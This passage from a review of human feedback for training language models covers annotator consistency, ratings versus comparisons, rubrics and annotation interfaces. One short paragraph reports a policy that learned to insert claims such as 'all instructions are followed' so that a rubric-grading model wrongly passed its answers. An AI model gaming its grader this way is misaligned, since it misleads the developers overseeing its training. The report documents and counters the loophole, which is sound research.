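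The cut-offs are only conventions, and Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is high enough should depend on its use. Nine annotators per answer cost nine times as much as one. The expense may be justified for a benchmark that will decide which of two systems is better, but a developer training a reward model might do better to buy one judgment each of nine different answers, as the TED experiment suggested. The ICC here also measures how well people distinguish all 200 answers from one another, while preference training depends on distinguishing two answers to the same prompt, which can be harder.

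The formula counts errors that raters share, such as a preference for long answers, as real differences between items, so high reliability doesn't rule them out. Nor does it mean that there is a single correct judgment. Average ratings from this study's two formats, reading and listening, favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts.

### Asking the same person twice

A self-consistency test gives an annotator the same item again, usually after enough other work for them to forget their previous answer. It can explain disagreement that an agreement coefficient only measures. Liljequist and colleagues point out that the noise in the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) combines plain error with the interaction between annotator and item, which is a particular person's lasting tendency to rate a particular item higher or lower than others do. The two can't be separated if each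 person rates each item only once.

Two sets of harmfulness ratings can have the same ICC but different sources of disagreement. If each set has a total variance of 100, of which 30 comes from differences between items, both have an ICC of 0.3. In the first set, 60 of the remaining 70 might come from lasting differences of opinion and 10 from slips, with the amounts reversed in the second. If the annotators rated everything again, the correlation between their old and new ratings would be 0.9 in the first set and 0.4 in the second. Better working conditions might make the second set more reliable but would hardly change the first.

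When students rated translations of TED talks, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for repeated ratings by the same student and 0.23 for ratings by different students. Much of the disagreement therefore came from students who would not have repeated their own answers.

Repeats are also useful when only one person judges each item, since agreement between annotators can't be calculated. Researchers can alter an item when they repeat it. Changing the wording shows whether annotators are reacting to the phrasing, and swapping the order of two answers shows whether they favour a position. Researchers can also ask about related items to see whether someone's answers are consistent.

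Ordinary repeats are fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is enough only to identify the least consistent annotators. If someone makes the same choice on 15 of 20 repeated comparisons, their consistency rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

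The test does nothing to detect consistent mistakes. The teacher who marks essays by length would pass it easily.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether some annotators have any preference to report, an idea they borrow from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave practically unrelated answers. He concluded that these people had no opinion and had answered because someone asked.

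The paper sorts responses into four kinds:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone with no preference on the matter.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording or mood could produce a different answer.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from the rating process, for example when someone misreads the task or the scale.
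- A **genuine preference** reflects what the person values, and should survive repetition and rewording, even if some views are still unsettled.

In the PRISM dataset, where people rated answers during live conversations, researchers looked for annotators who had rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive, and scored it 87 and then 54.

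The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so, as they acknowledge, these percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how they defined the term. Some of these inconsistencies may have a more ordinary explanation. For example, a person in a live conversation who rates "You're welcome!" 100 one day and 50 the next may be rating the conversation that came before it.

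PRISM leaves unclear how often its annotators are inconsistent. In the paper's main table, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) have a gap of 15 points or more. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) have such a gap.

The other test used PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicates. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. On those three, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned maximising power output.

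One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper lists this among its limits, along with the small number of pairs. Someone could reasonably disagree that the reactor prompts are equivalent, since "maximise power output" sounds more like an engineer's goal than sabotage does.

### The 18.6% figure

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This analysis didn't use repeated or reworded items. It grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

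$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random}}$$

This is a doubtful measure of inconsistency. The prompts deliberately range from harmless to dangerous, so two prompts about privacy may deserve very different ratings. An annotator who distinguishes between them will look less consistent than one who rates every privacy prompt 80.

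The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the rest. The researchers took this to suggest that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. It could equally mean that people who see most requests in a theme as harmful don't vary their ratings much within it.

The headline figure probably adds together two separate comparisons. In the detailed results, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. On that reading, removing the less consistent half flips about 11% of verdicts. Many of the prompts are borderline by design, so some verdicts would probably flip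 with any change of annotators, and a randomly chosen half would make a useful comparison.

Reversing a verdict also doesn't necessarily improve it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model. They found that age, politics, education and similar traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so developers couldn't easily screen them out in advance.

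### Is an unstable preference still a preference?

Preferences don't have to be fixed to be useful. Random-utility models, such as Bradley–Terry, assume that a person's choices vary. If someone prefers answer A to answer B 75% of the time, the model represents this as a mild preference for A, and a developer can sensibly train on that.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the same model can't distinguish a mild preference from no preference, or from a reaction to something irrelevant, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the answers.

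The first half of that objection seems weaker than the second. If people with no preference choose at random, they will split about evenly between A and B, and the fitted gap will correctly be close to zero. Their answers waste money and add noise, but the noise averages out with enough answers. They cause lasting error only if people without an opinion share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer.

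The PluriHarms pairs illustrate both outcomes. For two nearly identical questions about security research, 22% of annotators rated the two more than 30 points apart, but these individual differences cancelled out in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3, as the random-utility view predicts. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, even with 91 people rating both. If the two requests really are equivalent, the wording shifted the group's ratings as a whole, and adding annotators would not remove that shift.

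### Telling errors from differences in values

An annotator who prefers a summary because they missed a wrong date in it has made an error, but two people who disagree about whether a joke about religion is harmful may both have read it carefully. The accuracy formula doesn't apply to their disagreement, because there may be no right answer for $p$ to refer to.

The type of task can help indicate whether disagreements between annotators are errors. Kraus and Kroll contrast counting how often a name appears in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake, with recognising sexist or political language, where people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Many tasks fall between these two. But annotators sometimes misclick or get tired even on the most subjective tasks, so the type of task can't settle whether a particular disagreement is an error.

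An annotator who gives the same answer weeks later, and similar answers to related questions, is unlikely to be guessing, but may still be interpreting the question differently from other annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, and interviewing a few annotators would reveal the misunderstanding. If a clearer definition removes the disagreement, different values probably didn't cause it.

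Researchers also look for patterns in who disagrees. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated and more liberal annotators tended to rate them as less harmful. Random clicking can't easily explain these patterns. But the effects were small. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers note that the study's design limits how much traits can explain, since most of the variation comes from the prompts. Still, someone's age, education and politics are weak predictors of how they will rate a given prompt.

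Disagreements between groups of annotators are hard to detect when there are few annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments whose ratings formed two separate peaks and checked whether splitting the annotators into groups left a single peak in each. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some of the division remained within every possible group of three or more people. They suspect that the relevant group wasn't among the five. They estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis, far more than most datasets have. They conclude that race and gender consistently help explain the divisions, although the measured effect for Black annotators was negative in one dataset and positive in a closely related one.

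Even a clear difference between groups' ratings may come from what the groups know rather than what they value. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos mention coded insults that most annotators miss but members of the targeted group recognise. A majority vote would record such a comment as harmless, and the people who objected would look like a minority with unusual standards. Researchers can test whether missing knowledge explains the difference by explaining the insult to the other annotators and asking them to rate the comment again.

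## What annotators are asked to give: ratings, comparisons, corrections and explanations

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to convert the 180 °C in a cake recipe to Fahrenheit. The chatbot answers, "Multiply by 1.8 and add 32, so set your oven to 324 °F. Happy baking!" The method is right but the number is wrong, because 324 is the result before adding 32. The oven should be at 356 °F.

Developers can ask an annotator for many kinds of feedback on this answer:

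| Form | What the annotator might give | What stays unclear, or goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 3 out of 5 | Where the fault is, and what this person means by 3 |
| Comparison | Better than an answer of 200 °F | Whether either answer is any good |
| Comparison with ties or strength | "Slightly better" | How much "slightly" is |
| Ranking | Second of five answers | How far apart the answers are |
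| Marked passage | "324 °F" marked as bad | What should replace it |
| Correction | 324 changed to 356 | Whether the annotator's version is right |
| Written critique | "Right method, but it leaves out the 32" | How to turn the comment into a number |
| Rubric items | Explains the method: yes. Gives 356 °F: no. | Anything the criteria don't mention |

An annotator reads one answer to give a rating and two to make a comparison. Ranking $k$ answers yields $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so an annotator who puts five answers in order supplies ten. These give less information than ten separate comparisons, because misreading one answer can make four of them wrong. Anyone with a calculator can easily correct the oven answer, but correcting a legal brief is hard.

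### Personal scales

One annotator may give the oven answer a 3 because the method is right, and another may give it a 1 because the cake will turn out badly. They agree about the facts and disagree only about what deserves a 3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that both OpenAI and Anthropic found five-point ratings hard to calibrate across people for this reason.

Standardizing each person's ratings, as the TED researchers did, removes part of the problem. Suppose a strict annotator's ratings average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a lenient annotator's average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If both give the oven answer a 3, the standardized scores are +2 and −1. The strict annotator thought the answer was unusually good and the lenient one thought it was worse than usual, a difference the raw ratings don't show.

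Standardizing works only if the two annotators judged a similar mix of answers. If the strict one received worse answers, standardizing erases a real difference. It also removes some of the appeal of ratings, because a standardized score shows how an answer compares with that annotator's average rather than whether the answer is good.

### Two bad answers still produce a winner

Comparisons mostly avoid the problem that annotators use rating scales differently. A strict annotator and a lenient one can both prefer 324 °F to "About 200 °F, but every oven is different", even if they would have given the answers different ratings. But the data then records the 324 °F answer as preferred, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

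In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The researchers left those judgments out of training. This keeps a bad answer from counting as a winner, but it also removes the information that both answers were bad from the reward model's training data.

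Reward models trained on comparisons have the same limitation. On one benchmark, the NVIDIA team's best comparison-trained model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65, while the team's models trained to predict ratings mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". A developer who wants to discard every answer below some standard needs scores from a rating-trained model, because scores from a comparison-trained model can only be used to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

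Comparing answers to different prompts might put them all on one scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. However, that experiment used another reward model's scores as the ground truth, and people may find it hard to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a question about an oven and a request for a poem.

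### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings imply a preference for the higher-rated answer, but this often differs from the preference given in a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers rated the answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared them, with "equal" as an option. The ratings and comparisons implied different preferences 59.4% of the time. When GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs both ways, its ratings and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time.

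In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in about 45% of all cases, while the ratings favoured one answer and the comparison the other in only 14.2%. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Overall, the methods matched in 40.6% of cases. Given how often each method produced each result, they would have matched in about 33% by chance, so the kappa is only 0.11.

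Bansal and colleagues offer two explanations for why ratings and comparisons sometimes pick opposite winners. The better-supported one is that the disputed pairs were close in quality. Their ratings differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 for pairs where the two methods agreed. The other is that people apply different standards when rating than when comparing. According to the paper's summary, annotators rated dense answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. However, in the example the paper discusses, the people comparing liked an answer for its density, and the people rating marked it down for that.

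Another, simpler explanation is that different people did the rating and the comparing. People often disagreed even when they answered the same question. One annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when one side said "equal".

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference saw two answers together, rated each, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. Some of that consistency is probably artificial, since people who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 are unlikely to prefer the second. But the correlation suggests that the 60% figure is due in good part to the design of the 2023 experiment. The comparisons also captured differences too small for a five-point scale to record, since annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs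 with equal ratings.

The choice of question also affected how good the resulting systems appeared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. They measured how often people preferred the chosen answers to those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. An evaluation that repeats the training question may therefore overstate how good the system is, although the difference when people judged by rating is too small to mean much.

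### The theoretical case for comparisons

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, worked out what would have to be true for comparisons to beat ratings. They treat a rating as the true quality $r$ after bias and random noise $\varepsilon$ have distorted it:

$$\text{rating} = h(r, \varepsilon), \qquad \bar h(r) = \text{average rating of an output with quality } r$$

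They assume that $\bar h$ always rises with quality, so enough ratings would put outputs in the right order. But average ratings may not rise in proportion to quality. In their example, quality runs from 0 to 1 and $\bar h(r) = r^2$. Two poor answers with qualities of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, so it takes many more ratings to detect through the noise. Standardizing doesn't help, because it shifts and stretches the whole scale evenly, which leaves the relationship between ratings and quality curved.

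For comparisons, they assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the *true* quality, which allows random errors but no bent scale. The trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. With $n$ ratings on the bent scale, it can shrink as slowly as $1/n^{1/4}$. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons, but can take as many as sixteen times the ratings.

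Much of this advantage comes from the assumption that only ratings are biased, as Ji and colleagues show themselves. When they let comparisons depend on the same bent scale, the advantage disappeared. For a choice between two outputs, with average ratings between 0 and 1 and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{ratings needed}}{\text{comparisons needed}} < \frac{\sigma^2}{4}$$

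Ratings therefore need fewer samples unless their noise has a standard deviation of more than 2, twice the width of the scale. This result overstates the advantage of ratings because, with scores limited to between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula implies an implausibly high error rate for annotators' comparisons, as it did for the artificial comparisons in the TED study.

Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's comparisons are less biased than their ratings. That is plausible, and the lawyers' results in *JudgmentBench* are consistent with it, but the TED students' ratings trained a better system than their comparisons did. The theory can't settle the question, because the answer depends on how biased the annotators are at each task.

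### Ties and degrees of preference

A plain comparison records a strong preference and a near tie in the same way. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, but that Meta merged the top two for training and discarded the rest.

The paper proposes giving each label a number $z$, for example 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and training the reward model to minimise

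$$-z \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) - (1-z) \log P(B \text{ preferred to } A)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $z$. Training therefore moves the two scores together for a tie, towards a gap of about 1.1 for "slightly better", and further and further apart for a clear win.

The method assumes that labels average out to the share of the population that would prefer A, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree. In their experiments, finer labels helped most on unfamiliar data, where a small Llama reward model was right 76.7% of the time with two label options, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. On data like its training set, accuracy barely moved (93.3% to 93.7%).

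However, the labels came from a reward model rather than people, and the way it generated them guaranteed that the assumption held. The experiment therefore shows only that finer labels help if people use them as intended, which they may not. For example, if two answers to the oven question were identical except for a typo, nearly everyone would prefer the clean one but call it only slightly better.

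### A fair test of ratings against comparisons

Researchers can't easily evaluate ratings against comparisons when the two come from different datasets. HelpSteer2-Preference had both kinds of feedback for the same pairs of answers and trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known.

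| Training data | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then winner only | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The ratings model used regression to predict the rating itself. The others used the Bradley–Terry formula. Weighting by strength multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, so one "much better" judgment counted as much as three "slightly better" judgments.

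With a test of this size, sampling error alone makes each score uncertain by roughly half a point. The best versions of ratings and comparisons (93.0 and 92.7) are therefore indistinguishable, and the paper concludes that the form of feedback matters less than using all the information it contains. The combined model's lead is also modest, and that model was trained on more human judgments than the others.

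The strength labels made much less difference to a trained chatbot. Llama trained directly on the comparisons with DPO scored 52.8 on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, when the training used only the winner, and 52.9 when it weighted each comparison by strength. Both scores were slightly below the 55.7 Llama scored before this training. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model reached 85.0, so how the researchers used the feedback mattered far more than whether it included strength.

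In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of feedback types on simulated robots and cars. A program that knew the true reward produced 10,000 examples of each of six types, including ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions. A description is a score for a typical kind of situation instead of a particular run. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, and descriptions generally did best. Averaging the reward models trained on each of the six types matched the best single type for one robot but was no better than a typical single type for another.

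These results are weak evidence about which kind of feedback to ask people for, because the experiment counted a correction and a rating as one example each, although a correction would take a person much longer, and its corrections came from expert systems. However, how closely a reward model matched the true reward poorly predicted the performance of the system trained on it, so reward-model accuracy alone can't show which form of feedback is best.

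### Marked passages and corrections

Marking "324 °F" shows that the trouble with the oven answer is in one number, which a rating or comparison doesn't show. Marking needn't take much longer than comparing. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to read a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. Marking good and bad passages and ticking reasons as well took 455 seconds, only 9% more, presumably because careful reading takes most of the time either way.

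Annotators marked an average of 4.7 bad passages per answer. The researchers then had the chatbot rewrite its own answer one bad passage at a time, and treated each version as better than the one before. A single session yielded about ten comparisons instead of one. A model trained on these step-by-step comparisons reached an Elo score of 1634 in human comparisons with other versions. The model trained on ordinary comparisons reached 1465, and the untrained model 1383. Elo is a rating system from chess, and the first model's 169-point lead over the second implies winning about 73% of the time.

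Having more pairs wasn't the main source of the gain, since the score fell only to 1620 when the researchers cut the number to match the other methods. But the experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers, a model of 8 billion parameters and 263 human comparisons at the end. It also lacked an important control, a chatbot that rewrites its answers without human marks. The rewriting itself may have produced some of the improvement, as imitation produced most of the improvement in the eBay study.

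Annotators showed negligible agreement about which passages to mark, and CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects people noticing different things. If so, an unmarked passage may be fine, or the annotator may have missed it. No one checked that each rewrite was an improvement, either, so a chatbot told that "324 °F" is wrong could replace it with 340 °F, and training would still treat the change as an improvement.

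With a correction, the annotator supplies the correct figure, 356. The original and corrected answers also form an unusually clean comparison, because they differ only in the part the annotator fixed. But CH-Wang and colleagues note that editing is mentally demanding and hard to scale. Annotators also can't correct an answer unless they can produce the right one themselves.

### From critiques to rubrics

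A critique such as "Right method, but it leaves out the 32" contains more information than any of the forms above, but it is difficult to turn into training data. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators wrote reasons for their choices. A reward model that learned to write the reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same kind of model scored 90.0% when it learned only the choice. Six or seven thousand free-form explanations may have been too few or too varied to learn from.

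RLBFF instead turns critiques into yes-or-no criteria. Annotators had written up to three critiques of each answer in a large public dataset. A language model extracted criteria from them, such as "includes inline comments: no" for a piece of code, and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a criterion only if every other annotator of that answer had raised a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This filter removes many idiosyncratic complaints, but it also removes real faults that only one careful reader noticed, which could easily include the missing 32.

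A reward model trained to judge whether an answer meets a given criterion beat a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers, by 83.6% to 78.5% on one benchmark and 76.3% to 68.9% on another. Part of this lead came from the researchers choosing which criterion the model applied in each part of the test. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, its scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, which were still higher than the Bradley–Terry model's.

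The researchers also trained a chatbot. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the criteria-based reward model and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. This is one of the few direct measurements of a trained system, but the eight-point difference can't be attributed entirely to the form of the feedback, because only the criteria-based model reasoned step by step before scoring.

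Annotators can also write the criteria. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), Meta had experts write a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no questions for each prompt. For a request for hiking routes, the questions included whether the answer recommends five to eight hikes and whether it lists them from shortest to longest. Annotators then checked answers against each question and explained their verdicts. Meta used the rubrics and verdicts to train one model to write rubrics for new prompts and another to apply them, so that limited expert work could guide training on many more prompts.

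Training Llama 4 Maverick this way raised the share of answers that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1% on Meta's own test. Scores rose less on two other benchmarks, from 37.4 to 40.3 on one that also uses rubrics and from 89.9 to 90.0 on one where a program checks the instructions. An AI model graded the two rubric-based tests. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller run with expert criteria from the same collection, in which the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The final score is probably too high, because the researchers measured it on the same 81 prompts they had used to choose the best version of the model.

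Early in Meta's experiments, the policy learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the model applying the rubric sometimes wrongly accepted them. The researchers added a criterion against such remarks and another against unfinished answers, which stopped the problem in their tests. An advantage of rubrics is that developers can write a rule against a loophole once they notice it.

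*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that criteria written for each prompt worked better than one generic list for every prompt. "Does the answer give 356 °F?" is more useful to a judge than "Is the answer accurate?" Language models can now write adequate criteria. In *RubricArmor* (2026), every rubric-writing method tested improved all three models trained on its rubrics. Model-written criteria may still need human editing, because *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, found that rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than the models' own.

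### Choosing a form

Comparisons are the best default for judging tone, humour or poetry, because people can often choose between two answers without being able to list their criteria. Asking annotators how strongly they prefer their choice takes little extra effort and lets developers discard marginal choices. An option to reject both answers is worth adding wherever a bad answer could do harm.

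Ratings make more sense when the decision is about a single output, such as whether a translation is good enough to publish. Each score needs a written definition, and each annotator needs to rate enough outputs to show whether they are strict or lenient. Ratings are also the natural choice for users who see only one answer, although the eBay stars show that such ratings can be of little use.

Rubric items suit instructions with several definite requirements better than an overall score does, because an answer can fail one requirement and still make a good impression. Long factual answers often go wrong in a few places, so having annotators mark those passages makes better use of their reading time. If the annotator also knows what the passage should say, as anyone with a calculator does in the oven example, a correction is worth the extra effort. None of these forms helps if the annotator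 doesn't notice that 324 is wrong. A comparison can then do harm, since an annotator who hasn't checked the calculation may choose the wrong answer because it includes a cheerful "Happy baking!"

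## How the screen and the instructions change judgments

After choosing a form of feedback, developers still have to decide what the screen looks like, which answer comes first and how to word the question. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, criticizes alignment researchers for usually treating these choices as implementation details. Survey researchers have known for decades that such choices affect people's answers. For example, people asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television answer differently from people asked whether it should "allow" them. Wording affects answers to questions about opinions more than answers to questions about facts.

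### The same tweets on five screens

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether screen layout also affects the trained model. They had 917 crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

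| Layout | Labelled offensive (%) | Labelled hate speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8 | 29.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5 | 28.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4 | 33.5 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0 | 31.8 |

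The fourth layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than the first, from the same tweets and definitions. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. One tick is enough to finish a tweet on that screen, so someone who has marked a tweet as offensive can move on without considering whether it is also hate speech. That would explain the low numbers, though the experiment didn't test it. People who went through their tweets twice also used the second label less often than people who had started with it, perhaps because they were tired.

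The researchers then trained a separate copy of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested each copy on new tweets with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on labels from the single screen did worst on offensive language. These differences are modest, and the models predicted labels from their own layout no better than labels from the others. This is some evidence against the models having learned different concepts of hate speech from different layouts.

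If each tweet has a correct label, the layout is a source of error; otherwise, it partly determines what counts as hate speech. Hiring more annotators won't remove this effect in either case, because everyone who uses the same screen is influenced in the same way.

### Order, length and sound

In the study of chatbot answers that people either read or heard, Broukhim and colleagues presented the two answers to each prompt one after the other. Participants rated whichever came second about 2.6 points higher on the 100-point scale, with no significant difference between readers and listeners. Developers can deal with this fairly easily by randomising the order, so that each answer benefits equally often and the shared error becomes a random one. Individual annotators will seem to disagree more, but the average will be fairer.

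Length is harder to deal with because it is part of the answer. Longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, which isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer answer may be more useful. But readers and listeners judged the same words, and length raised readers' ratings about 40% more than listeners', so at least that difference must come from the format. The researchers suggest this is because listeners can't skim an answer or see its length at a glance.

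Listeners also preferred one answer over the other on smaller rating differences, with a median gap of 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who converted ratings into comparisons and treated any gap below 25 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' stated preferences but fewer than half of the readers'.

Listeners and readers often favoured different answers, with the same answer winning in both groups for 53 of 100 prompts. Two groups of nine readers would also disagree sometimes, so format can't explain every mismatch. However, a statistical model that let the effect of format vary by prompt fitted the ratings significantly better than one that didn't. The winner changed for 68% of prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation, and for 35% of the others. In their written reasons, listeners more often mentioned the user and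 being helped, while readers more often mentioned detail. Developers therefore can't safely train a voice assistant on judgments of written answers, though they do this when they convert existing text datasets to speech.

### Breaking long answers into claims

To compare two long answers, an annotator has to remember what the first one covered while reading the second. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface designed to make this easier. A language model splits each answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. The interface shows the two lists side by side, fades claims less relevant to the question, draws lines between similar claims, and labels each line with a keyword. The original answers stay visible.

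In the main experiment, 160 crowd workers each made five comparisons with this interface and five with ordinary text. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the one recorded in a public dataset from Anthropic. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with ordinary text to 66.3% with the interface, and each judgment took 18 seconds longer on average. Among answers given with less than complete certainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Annotators who are unsure presumably benefit most from help in finding the differences.

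The extra time DxHF takes seems worthwhile. If annotators made independent errors, a majority vote of three people using ordinary text would be right about 67% of the time, only slightly more often than one person using DxHF. The two additional judgments would take at least 20 seconds, since the study excluded anyone who spent less than 10 seconds on each.

It is less clear that the judgments became more valid. Two people judging answers of this kind agree only about 63% of the time, so many of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with whoever labelled the original dataset. The study also used only ten pairs of answers, none of which needed specialist knowledge. A follow-up with 36 people compared the full interface (66.7% accuracy) with versions without the connecting lines (65.7%) or the fading (63%), but these differences are well within sampling error.

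One participant warned that reading a list of claims could replace reading the answer as a whole. Shi and colleagues agree that the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. They also acknowledge that the language model could bias judgments through the claims it emphasises, which is a risk with any AI-written analysis shown to annotators.

### Ties, "I don't know" and ranking several outputs

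Layout can also affect what people do when they have no clear preference. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues; written in 2022, this version published in 2026) compared six interfaces with 360 participants. A program proposed news summaries or colour settings for a photo, a participant judged them, and the program used the judgments to choose its next proposals. Participants could stop after a few rounds if they were satisfied.

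In some interfaces, people rated one output at a time or chose between two. In others, they rated or ranked several at once. The most elaborate interface let people drag outputs into labelled positions from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which recorded both a ranking and the distances between outputs. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

People who rated one output at a time needed more rounds than people who chose between two. Judging several outputs took longer per round than choosing between two, but not significantly longer per output. When people ranked summaries, those who couldn't give two outputs the same rank chose "I don't know" roughly six times as often as those who could. Some of them apparently used it to mean "about the same", so a developer who counted those answers would overestimate how often annotators were unable to judge.

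Ou and colleagues recommend the drag-and-drop interface and report that it led to the best results. Their statistics support this for photos but not for summaries, where the results table shows no significant advantage over the other two ranking interfaces. The main measures of success, people's own ratings and the program's estimate of their preferences, also depend on the interface. The summaries became shorter over the rounds but no closer to a human-written summary. People were not significantly more satisfied with the drag-and-drop interface than with a simple choice between two outputs, which the researchers recommend for quick decisions.

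### Clearer instructions and higher agreement

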